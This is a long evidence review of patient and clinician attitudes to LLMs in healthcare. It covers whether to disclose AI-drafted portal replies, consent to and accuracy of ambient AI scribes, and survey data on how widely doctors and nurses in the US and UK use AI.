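GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models may write better replies. That could increase the advantage Cavalier and colleagues found for AI-written text, but it would not necessarily change the penalty for labelling a reply as AI-written, which appears even when the text is identical. The penalty may depend more on how used to AI people have become. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment published in June 2026, participants judged advice credited to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source accounted for only about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings that other factors left unexplained, and about 1% of the equivalent variation in judgments of whether the person in the story should take the advice.

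Real patients also seem to like LLM-written explanations. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026) reports that patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher than hospitals' web pages on a seven-point scale. But it is easier to outscore a web page than a reply from one's own doctor. The scoping review of portal messaging counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, and most used simulated messages or old ones with the names removed. Researchers therefore know much more about how people rate such replies in tests than about how patients feel when they receive one.

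Interviews and focus groups add some detail. Patients in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) were cautiously optimistic about AI in portal messages. They liked it for reminders and summaries of test results but doubted it could tailor a message to one person's life. They also wanted AI text kept distinct from the clinician's own writing. Men interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) disagreed about whether a doctor needs to mention AI. One compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about. Another wanted to know so he could tell how much AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

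### Should providers tell patients anyway?

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 72% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when AI is used in their care, according to *Patients want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Doctors often explain lab results by portal message, and 80% wanted to be told if AI was used to explain them. Nearly half weren't sure whether AI had already been used in their care, according to Healthcare Dive.

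The law often lets providers decide whether to tell patients that they use AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, now in force, requires a disclaimer when generative AI produces a patient communication about clinical matters, but it exempts written messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). That exemption covers the ordinary AI-drafted reply. Elsewhere in the US, consent law does not require disclosure in most cases, as the law professor Sara Gerke explained in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is stricter and requires providers to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when a patient deals with an AI system directly.

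If disclosing AI use makes patients less satisfied, providers have a motive not to disclose it. Cavalier and colleagues argue that they should disclose it anyway, out of respect for patients' autonomy. They say patients are entitled to information relevant to their care, including where their information comes from, and that doctors, who already know much more than patients, should not widen that gap by hiding things. Ruben and colleagues also call disclosure an ethical imperative, even though their own results show that it has a downside.

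Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disputes the general principle that they are. He argues that doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, textbooks and past patients without listing them, and that they need not disclose software that supports a decision either. He also argues that patients' reactions alone cannot create a duty to disclose. Many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. He fears that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid blame, as though a patient who had been warned about a poor system had accepted responsibility for its mistakes. In support of his position, he wrote that there was no evidence of people being averse to doctors who use such systems, as opposed to the systems themselves, but the advertisement experiment found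 some a few months later.

Hatherley was writing about tools that inform a doctor's judgement. His comparison with textbooks works less well for messages, because nobody thinks a textbook was written to them personally. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient who wants to hear from the doctor who knows her, asks about her potassium result, and the reply begins with a sentence about how worrying this must be for her. She will take this as her doctor's own sympathy. If an LLM wrote the sentence and the doctor approved it at a glance, she is mistaken about something that matters to her, and the provider could easily have corrected the mistake.

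Disclosure may also fail to inform patients. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues discuss, doubts that patients would learn much from being told only that AI was involved, but thinks a full account of the technology and its risks might overwhelm them. Doctors in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also feared overloading patients, and adding to their own paperwork. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues think providers should choose which tools to disclose, since disclosing every one could overwhelm patients and erode trust.

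Telling patients that AI drafted a message lowered their ratings by only 0.09 or 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and Cavalier and colleagues conclude that this small drop should not stop providers from disclosing it. A large drop would hardly have justified secrecy either, because it would have shown that patients care a great deal about who writes to them.

The best practical argument for not telling patients that AI helped write a message is that disclosure could harm some of them by making them less willing to follow sound advice, as in the UK experiment by Reis and colleagues. But those participants were judging advice to an imaginary person on a platform they had never used, and their stated willingness may not predict whether patients take their tablets. Not telling patients also has risks that no one-off survey can measure. Senior doctors at UC San Diego Health, which has labelled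 its AI-assisted replies since it began using them, argue that such replies can differ noticeably from a clinician's usual style and make patients doubt their authenticity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*.

The wording of a disclosure therefore matters, and current wordings are rather vague. Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five disclosures, and 893 did so. The favourite, which 33% put first, was the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." UC San Diego's notice says that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that the named physician reviewed and edited it. Neither mentions AI, and a patient could easily take either to mean a standard template. The survey favourite also names the doctor as the writer, which would be misleading if the LLM had written nearly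 all of the message. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) recommends telling patients what the LLM did, how far a person checked it and whether their information left the institution. This would take two or three sentences, with a link to more detail.

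## Will patients let AI listen to a consultation and write the notes?

An ambient scribe needs a recording of everything people say in the room, including a patient's asides and a spouse's interruptions, whereas an LLM drafting a portal message works from text the patient chose to send. Most patients agree to be recorded when their doctor asks. But in a Californian survey of 2,202 patients whose visits had been recorded, about a fifth did not want the scribe again, and in other surveys many people were uneasy about recording talk of sex, drugs or depression.

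### From speech to medical record

Before recording, the doctor tells the patient about the AI scribe and asks for permission, though some clinics rely partly on a sign. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians then started recording in a phone app and stopped at the end of the visit. The software usually produced a draft note less than a minute later. Scribes convert the speech to text, which an LLM organises into the sections of a clinical note. The clinician corrects the draft and files it in the patient's record, where the patient can often read it online.

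Recordings of consultations may be kept after the visit. The University of California, Davis (UC Davis) has its recordings deleted within 10 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. In New York, a product team told one physician that it would store the conversations for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the software.

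Some patients mind being recorded, some mind where the recording goes, and others worry that the note will be wrong. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of wrong notes from 17 family doctors in and around Toronto. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. A man's note included his wife's sore leg. Another note left out a woman's metastatic cancer, which she and her doctor both knew about and had no need to mention. Huang and colleagues did their fieldwork in late 2024, so newer scribes may make fewer of these mistakes.

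### How many patients are willing

UC Davis surveyed its primary care patients in early 2024, before it introduced AI scribes. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,893 of the 9,171 patients emailed (21%) completed the survey. Of the respondents, 48% (about one in ten of those invited) expected a scribe to improve the visit and 19% expected it to make the visit worse.

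The respondents were also older than the clinics' patients as a whole, with 87% over 50 compared with about 45%. But age probably made little difference to the overall result. About 24% of respondents aged 50 or under expected a worse visit, compared with 18% of older ones, so weighting the two groups to match the clinics' patients would raise the overall figure from 19% to only about 22%. Weighting can't show what the people who ignored the email thought.

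Between May and July 2025, Stanford Health Care added questions about AI scribes to its routine survey for patients whose doctor had just used one. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.6% of 2,202 respondents wanted the doctor to use the scribe again and 18.9% did not. Because 60% of respondents were at least 70 and only 10% were under 50, this is good evidence about older patients who fill in surveys but weaker evidence about everyone else. Shah and colleagues also didn't know how many people had received the survey.

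For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic, 54 of whom answered the questions on AI scribes. With so few respondents, each person accounts for nearly two percentage points. People also have little reason to keep a broken wrist secret, so the answers may not apply to a family doctor's surgery or a psychiatric clinic.

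The general public is more divided. In April 2026, YouGov polled 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, which gathers patients' views of health and care services. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that about as many people supported introducing scribes across the National Health Service (NHS) as opposed it, but 21% were strongly opposed and only 11% strongly in favour.

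| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | For | Neutral, unsure or no answer | Against |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | 1,893 patients, before scribes arrived | Likely effect on the visit | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Shah and colleagues | 2,202 patients, after a scribe visit | Using it again | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 fracture patients | Opting in | 48% | 28% | 24% |
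| Healthwatch | 4,039 adults | The government's plan for the NHS | 38% | 25% | 37% |

Some of the opposition in the Healthwatch poll may be to the government or its plan, since people can dislike a national programme and still let their own doctor use AI to take notes. In a 2024 poll of 1,006 Americans commissioned by Ohio State University's medical centre, 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment (Medical Xpress, 2024).

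The main attraction for patients is more attention from the doctor. Among the UC Davis respondents, 23% complained that typing made the visit impersonal or distracted the doctor, and 42% of the comments on possible benefits were about better human contact. Patients whose doctors have used a scribe often report this benefit. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. But the improvement may be too small to change how people rate their care overall. AMIA's *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (2026) includes a study of about 50,000 patient surveys at Sutter Health, in which patients were about equally likely to recommend their provider whether or not the provider had used a scribe.

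### What a fuller explanation does

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) examines how patients at NYU Langone Health in New York consent to AI scribes. During 2024 the researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who used scribes. They also paid 103 patients, who all reported having had a visit with a scribe, to complete an hour-long survey. These patients were 37 on average, much younger than the Stanford respondents, and about four in five were graduates.

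Of the 103 people asked, 74.8% were comfortable with their doctor using an AI scribe. After reading a brief request for consent, 84 (81.6%) agreed. Only 57 (55.3%) agreed to a longer version that described the AI features, how the data would be stored and the companies involved. At least 27 people, about a third of those who accepted the brief version, therefore did not accept the longer one.

That is too many to put down to chance, but the cause is less certain. Lawrence and colleagues compared the same patients' answers to both versions instead of randomly giving each patient one. Seeing the longer version alongside the brief one may have made patients suspect that something had been left out. The longer version also added several kinds of detail at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. My best guess is the involvement of companies, since 59.2% of the patients did not want their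 data shared with the scribe's vendor. One patient called using AI with a for-profit company in this way "completely unacceptable".

At least 34% of the patients must have been comfortable with a scribe but opposed to sharing their data with its vendor, even though the vendor normally has to process what patients say. Many of them may not have known this, or may have thought of the scribe as belonging to their doctor.

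In Healthwatch's poll, 63% said that information on how their data is used would make them more comfortable, which seems to contradict the New York result. Respondents probably imagined reassuring information, whereas the New York patients read about actual arrangements and disliked some of them. A hospital might therefore gain more trust by storing recordings for less time or limiting what the vendor may do with them than by explaining its existing terms in more detail.

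### Why hardly anyone refuses

Refusals are rare in routine use. Doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, used scribes in 2,576,627 visits in Northern California between October 2023 and December 2024. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of this programme in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when staff followed a standard procedure for telling them about the scribe, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. In New York, 18.4% turned down even the brief request.

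Part of the difference may be that the New York patients were answering a survey, so refusing had no consequences. In the consulting room, it may mean watching the doctor type. In a small palliative care pilot, described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead with the scribe.

However, many people who agree to a scribe have reservations. Every Stanford respondent had just had a visit with a scribe. Their doctors had to tell them about the recording, and they could decline, yet 416 did not want a scribe again. Kaiser Permanente surveyed 118 patients after scribe visits and found that 8% felt some discomfort and 26% were neutral. None thought the scribe had made the visit worse, according to Feldheim (2025), *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*. Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate is therefore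 a good guide to how often patients will stop a doctor using a scribe, but it greatly understates how many would rather not have one.

Giving patients little information probably prevents some refusals, since refusals in New York rose from 18% with a brief request to 45% with a longer one. But it can't explain why so many more people refused the brief request in New York than refused at Kaiser Permanente, where patients may have learned even less from a sign or a few spoken words.

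Trust in one's own doctor may explain more. At the fracture clinic, 30 of 54 patients trusted their doctor to use a scribe appropriately, while 26 trusted the healthcare system to protect their data. Several New York patients said they agreed because they trusted their doctor, and physicians there heard things like "Anything to help you, Doc." But 29 of the fracture patients said a clinician's recommendation would not affect whether they agreed, and six said it would make them less likely to agree. People may underestimate how much a doctor's request sways them, particularly when they are in a waiting room and only imagining the request.

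Some patients may agree because refusing is awkward. One New York physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient suggested that the front desk should ask instead, so that nobody feels pressured. This explanation is plausible, but these studies don't test it. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning whether patients get the same request from their doctor, from a receptionist or through the portal, and comparing how many refuse.

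Clinicians also choose whom to ask. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe. One Toronto doctor usually doesn't suggest a first use of the scribe in a very sensitive appointment, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. A clinician quoted in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* would probably not use one with patients who have delusions about devices listening to them. This is considerate, but it lowers the refusal rate by leaving out the people most likely to refuse.

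Patients can't refuse an AI scribe they don't know about. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with a recent appointment were not aware that a scribe had been used. Many of their clinicians won't have used one, but some patients who wrote to Healthwatch had found out only afterwards. One learned by chance, a few days after an appointment, that the surgery was using AI, and "felt violated".

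### Holding back in front of a scribe

Patients who agree to a recording can still protect themselves by saying less. In New York, 35.0% of respondents said they were more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% for sexual health and 51.5% for illicit activity. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% said a scribe would not change how they behaved. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient was "terrified" that someone could use information about women's health against her.

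The British answers follow a similar pattern. Healthwatch found that 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 29% for discussions of sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), one teenage participant feared that an imaginary "ScribeBot" would write down a secret and the doctor would then tell the patient's parents.

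These are mostly predictions, and people may talk more freely than they expect to. One allied health clinician at first avoided asking patients with eating disorders for permission to use the scribe, then found no barrier to using it with them. Some doctors have seen patients hold back. One Toronto doctor's patient agreed to the scribe but later asked for it to be turned off. Another patient did not want a very sensitive matter recorded, even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought he objected to anyone else forming an opinion of him.

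Doctors will often miss self-censorship because they don't know what a patient has left out. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with high blood pressure, drinks half a bottle of wine most nights. She might admit this to her doctor if she weren't being recorded, but with a phone recording on the desk she says she has a glass now and then. The scribe writes that down correctly, and the doctor prescribes a stronger tablet when it would have been better to advise her to drink less. To find out how often this happens, researchers could randomly switch scribes on or off and compare what patients tell their doctors with their answers to a confidential questionnaire.

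The benefits and risks are both large in mental health care. Kaiser Permanente's mental health clinicians were among the most likely to use AI scribes, and a Toronto doctor said mental health patients felt "more heard" when the doctor wasn't typing. But being recorded may also deter people from raising their mental health at all. One person quoted in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) felt uncomfortable having conversations with a therapist recorded, and declined.

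### What patients ask for

Most people want to be told when an AI scribe is taking notes. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 72% of US adults thought providers should tell patients when AI takes notes. In Healthwatch's poll, 81% wanted professionals to tell them and ask for their consent, and another 11% didn't need to be asked each time but wanted to be able to opt out. The NHS does not require staff to get opt-in consent, because scribes support a patient's direct care, but its guidance says staff should tell patients at the start of the session.

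Patients also want the explanation to come from a person. The fracture patients rated 13 statements and agreed most strongly that clinicians should explain how they use AI. At UC Davis, 57% wanted to hear about it in conversation, and 43% wanted to know when they made the appointment. Doctors have little time for this. One doctor in the Toronto study needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient, and could not fully answer questions about data storage.

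Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking for consent in two steps. Patients would get the details before the visit, through the portal or at the front desk, and the doctor would confirm their choice in the room. This would save the doctor time and let people refuse without doing so face to face, though some would click "agree" without reading. Patients could also agree to an AI scribe for routine matters but not for a mental health assessment.

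Assurances about data matter to patients at least as much as the explanation. Nearly all the New York patients said knowing where the audio went (96.1%) and who had access to it (98.1%) was important to their decision. When the fracture patients chose what would make them more comfortable, 23 picked assurances about data protection, 17 the chance to review notes, 16 an explanation from staff and 10 a clear consent process.

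Accuracy was the most common worry at UC Davis, raised in 39% of the comments about concerns, compared with 15% for privacy. In Healthwatch's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's work. A health professional who wrote to Healthwatch found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, while another person said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch concluded that it is still unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes.

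Patients can catch some of these mistakes if they see the note. A participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to review the note before it went into the record. Such a review can be quick. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania doctor who showed her patient the AI summary at the end of a 30-minute check-up.

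Finally, people want to be able to refuse the use of AI in their care. Yam and colleagues found that 53% of Americans felt they had little or no say over whether providers used it, and 63% wanted more say. UC Davis lets patients opt out of AI scribes and ask for corrections to their notes. Healthwatch recommends that professionals turn the scribe off for sensitive topics when a patient asks, and that regulators set out how patients can opt out for one consultation or permanently.

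## What do doctors and nurses think of using LLMs?

Most American doctors now use AI at work, and British family doctors are catching up quickly. They use it mainly for reading and writing, and most British users say it has reduced their workload. Many also worry, mainly about who is liable for mistakes, what happens to patients' data and whether doctors will lose skills. Surveys of nurses are weaker and give very different figures.

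### How many doctors use AI?

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), put the share of doctors using AI in their practices at 81%, compared with 38% in 2023, but the 81% includes people who may not use AI at all.

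The American Medical Association asked doctors which of 17 listed uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, 19% chose none and 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association's full report combines the unsure doctors with those who chose a use and labels the total "any awareness or use", which is odd because being unsure what a practice offers doesn't show awareness of AI. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so its 38% should be compared with the 72%. On the same basis, use was 48% in the previous survey, in November 2024 (American Medical Association, 2025), so most of the growth since 2023 has come after that survey.

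British figures are lower. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added questions about AI to the yearly survey of the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for family doctors (GPs). The trust's report, *How are GPs using AI?*, gives the answers of 2,108 practising GPs. A separate series of GP surveys covers only generative AI. The results of its three waves appear in *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024), *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026).

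| Survey | Fieldwork | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| American Medical Association | January–February 2026 | Any of 17 listed uses | 72% |
| Nuffield Trust | July–August 2025 | "Currently using any AI tools" as a GP | 28% |
| Blease and colleagues | Early 2024 | Generative AI in clinical practice | 20% |
| Blease and colleagues | January 2025 | The same | 25% |
| Blease and colleagues | January 2026 | The same | 52% |

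The surveys behind the American 81% and the British 28% differ in more than nationality. Unsure doctors account for nine points of the gap. The Americans also answered about five months later, at a time when use among British GPs seems to have been rising very fast. They came from every specialty, and only a quarter worked in primary care. They were also given a list, which would remind a doctor of translation software that she might forget if asked simply whether she used any AI tools. The definition of AI probably matters less, since both surveys covered much more than LLMs.

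A survey of family doctors in ten countries suggests that nationality explains only part of the gap. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, asked 10,895 of them the same question between March and September 2025. New Zealand had the highest share using AI, at 55%, and Canada came second with 46%, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The American share was therefore at most 46%. If British family doctors would have answered this survey much as they answered the Nuffield Trust's, the American and British shares were at most 18 points apart.

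The British surveys also disagree. Blease and colleagues found a figure of 52%, compared with 28% in the Nuffield Trust's survey five months earlier, even though they counted only generative AI and the Nuffield Trust counted AI of any kind. One reason is that Blease and colleagues ask whether a GP has *ever* purposely used it, so a single experiment with ChatGPT counts. The samples also differ. The Royal College emailed its members and about 5% responded, while Blease and colleagues recruited through Doctors.net.uk, a website for doctors, and gave each respondent a £7.50 shopping voucher. Doctors who spend time on such a site may be keener on technology than most. But Blease and colleagues used the same website, voucher and main question in 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 25% to 52% is probably mostly real.

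The same survey can support very different figures for how many doctors use AI. In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians, most of whose members are hospital doctors, asked 571 of them how often they used AI in clinical practice. Of these, 16% said daily, 15% weekly, and 39% monthly or rarely. A newspaper could report that 31% used AI by counting only those who used it at least weekly, or 70% by counting everyone who used it at all.

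### Paperwork and the time it saves

American doctors use AI mostly for work involving text. In 2026, 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. They also used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), for visit notes, charts or billing codes (28%), and to draft portal messages (19%). Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Among the British GPs in the Nuffield Trust's survey who used AI, 57% used it for clinical notes, 45% for professional development, 44% for administration and 28% to support clinical decisions.

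Many doctors hope AI will lighten their workload. When the American Medical Association asked them how AI could affect their wellbeing and burnout, 73% chose less administrative work and 70% chose handing over some clinical tasks. Of the 522 surveyed British GPs who had used generative AI by January 2026, 70% said it had reduced their work burden, almost the same share as a year earlier. The question went to everyone who had ever used it, so the other 30% probably include some who tried it and gave up. This makes the result more convincing than a survey of current users would be.

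One senior GP, quoted in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), estimated that an ambient scribe saved "a good 60 minutes" of administration a day, but the C.D. Howe Institute puts the saving in the more rigorous studies at seven to 22 minutes. The GP may have saved more time than most, or the work may feel shorter because it is less tiring.

The British government hopes that GPs will use the time they save with AI to see more patients. In the Nuffield Trust's focus groups, GPs said they mostly used it to rest and work less overtime. Fisher (2025), a GP who helped run the research, suggests in *AI*, a blog post on the findings, that this "may not be such a bad thing either". In the survey, 44% of the GPs who expected to leave general practice within five years gave stress as a reason, so finishing earlier might keep some of them in the job, though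 nobody has yet measured whether it does.

In the American survey, 76% of doctors thought AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients, but only 37% were more excited than concerned about using it more, while 40% were equally excited and concerned. Most expected it to help with efficiency (78%) and diagnosis (74%). Privacy was the one area where more of them expected harm (41%) than help (13%). Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that they were split on the relationship between doctor and patient, which 38% expected AI to help and 34% expected it to harm.

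### Liability, privacy and unapproved tools

British GPs' most common concern about AI is professional liability. In the Royal College of General Practitioners' *GP Voice Survey* (2025), which included questions from the Nuffield Trust, 86% were concerned about liability, 84% about a lack of regulation, and 78% each about clinical errors and patient privacy. GPs who used AI were less worried than those who didn't, but 80% of them were still concerned about liability. Fisher describes a fear raised in the focus groups that a GP would overlook a mistake introduced by AI and be held responsible when a patient came to harm.

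American doctors set similar conditions. Most (88%) said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy and would keep monitoring it. Almost as many (86%) wanted their own practice or hospital and the supplier of its records system to guarantee privacy. Fewer than half cared much whether their colleagues used the tool or their leaders recommended it. Over half (55%) wanted to be consulted before their practice adopted AI, and a further 30% wanted responsibility for it.

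The American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear rules on liability ranked highest, with 31% of doctors putting them first. Requirements to get patients' consent and to tell patients about AI took the last two places, although most patients want to be told. Doctors may still think patients should know, because the question was about what would reassure doctors, and telling patients doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake.

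Many doctors use AI tools they found themselves. The Nuffield Trust found that 13% of all GPs used only AI that their practice had supplied, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. Among GPs using AI, more wrote notes with a tool from the practice (37%) than with one of their own (20%), but more used their own tools for clinical decisions (19%) than used the practice's (9%).

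GPs aren't necessarily forbidden to use a tool they find independently, because GP partners run their practices and can approve software themselves. But few GPs get much guidance. In January 2025, only 11% told Blease and colleagues that their employer had encouraged them to use generative AI in the past year, and 3% said their employer had prohibited it. 95% had received no training in it from their employer. The 35 GPs who reported a ban were more likely than others to use generative AI, possibly because bans followed heavy use or because only users noticed them. Local rules also vary. Some of the boards that oversee NHS care in an area forbid all AI, while others encourage GPs to test it.

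ChatGPT was still the most popular tool in January 2026, used by 67% of those who had tried generative AI. Blease and colleagues also compared partners with locums, who fill in at practices temporarily. Among those who had used generative AI, 47% of locums had used it to suggest possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of partners. Only 66 of the users were locums, so the figures are rough, but the difference is plausible because a locum may have no access to the practice's scribe and no familiar colleague to ask about a diagnosis.

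In the American survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI that their institution had not provided, compared with 42% when using AI that it had provided. Like patients who upload their records to a chatbot despite worrying about privacy, some doctors still use AI from outside their institution because it is useful now and the harm is uncertain.

### Patients who consult AI first

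Most doctors (70%) think patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health is positive or makes no difference, though their views depend on the task. For questions about medication, 68% would want patients to use AI at least sometimes, and 64% would for questions about general health. But 49% would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results, such as a biopsy report, and 46% said the same of radiology.

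Doctors were more evenly divided on ordinary laboratory results, which many patients already take to chatbots. In the same survey, 43% wanted patients to use AI for these results at least sometimes, and 37% rarely or never. The doctors did not give reasons, but a potassium reading slightly out of range is usually easier to explain than a possible cancer, and less frightening to get wrong.

Patients don't tell their doctors about most of their AI use. About 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most had told them so, and 29% could not recall any patient doing so.

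### Nurses, and doctors in other countries

Estimates of how many American nurses use AI at work in 2026 range from a quarter to more than two-thirds. The *2026 State of Nursing Survey* (2026), by the website Nurse.org, found that 25% do. A survey of 2,240 nurses by the recruitment company Incredible Health found 44%, up from 15% a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* (2026). Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI to clinicians, claims in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* that 70% use it at least weekly.

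*Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) reports the best documented of these surveys. In June and early July 2026, 1,136 practising nurses from an opt-in panel answered questions about generative AI, and 65% had used it for a work task at least once in the past year. Managers made up 16% of the sample, compared with 7% of the workforce, and advanced practice nurses were also over-represented. Both groups probably do more desk work than ward nurses. Of the 394 nurses who said they had not used generative AI for work in the past year, 40 said in another question that they used it weekly or daily for clinical tasks. Carter attributes this to the second question having no time limit, but anyone who uses a tool every week has used it in the past year, so I suspect that some people answered carelessly.

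Many nurses have doubts about AI, though those who use it trust it more. Nurse.org's *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't, and that 39% of all nurses were unsure whether the AI in their workplace was safe. TechTarget reports that in *Clinician of the Future 2026*, an international survey by the publisher Elsevier, 42% of nurses considered AI tools trustworthy, while 80% thought AI would become a critical assistant within five to ten years. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, American nurses most often named accuracy as their main concern (33%), followed by a lack of human interaction (18%) and privacy (16%).

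Workplace rules on AI are patchy for nurses too. In Carter's survey, 47% said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 33% said it had none and 21% didn't know. Nurses who didn't know were less likely to use AI than those who said there was no policy, even after Carter adjusted for role, training and other differences. Uncertainty about the rules may put some nurses off using AI, but nurses who don't use it also have little reason to find out whether a policy exists.

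Outside the US, good evidence on nurses is scarce. *Exploring the application of generative artificial intelligence in nursing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 Chinese provinces, but used a convenience sample that mixed interns with qualified nurses and managers. Interview studies are more common, but most of those reviewed in *Registered nurses' experiences with generative artificial intelligence* covered a single setting or group. In the US, *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice* (Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues, 2026) found that most nurses in one large health system had little experience of generative AI, which fits the lower national estimates better than the higher ones.

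There is more on doctors elsewhere, but much of it comes from people who chose to try AI, which leaves out those with no interest in it. The C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* reports that more than 10,000 Canadian primary care clinicians signed up within two weeks for a free one-year licence for an ambient scribe, and that about 90% considered the tools valuable. It also reports that all 20 scribes assessed by Ontario officials produced some incorrect medical information, so the clinicians must have found the tools worth having despite the corrections, or missed some of the mistakes.

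German doctors are open to using AI for administration but wary of letting it talk to patients. In a report by the medical website Medscape, 47% firmly rejected AI communicating directly with patients, according to the regional news site Niederlausitz aktuell. Blease and colleagues note that research on doctors in other European countries is lacking.

### Will doctors lose their skills?

In the American survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Fewer chose one of the top two points on the five-point scale of concern: 70% for current medical students and junior doctors, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves.

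The worry about students is easy to justify. An experienced doctor who stops writing her own list of possible diagnoses may get rusty, but she has made thousands of such lists. A student who has always had an LLM to suggest one may never learn to make one, and then can't tell when the LLM's list is bad. It is harder to justify doctors worrying more about their colleagues' skills than their own, because the respondents are one another's colleagues. Some are probably too confident about their own skills or too pessimistic about everyone else's.

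Doctors early in their careers were the most worried about losing their own skills. Of those with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Newer doctors have less experience to fall back on and much longer to go before they retire. They may also rely on AI more. In Britain, 67% of GPs aged 35 or under had used generative AI by January 2026, compared with 36% of those aged 56 or over. Primary care doctors (34%) were more worried than surgeons (24%), perhaps because chatbots can't yet perform surgery.

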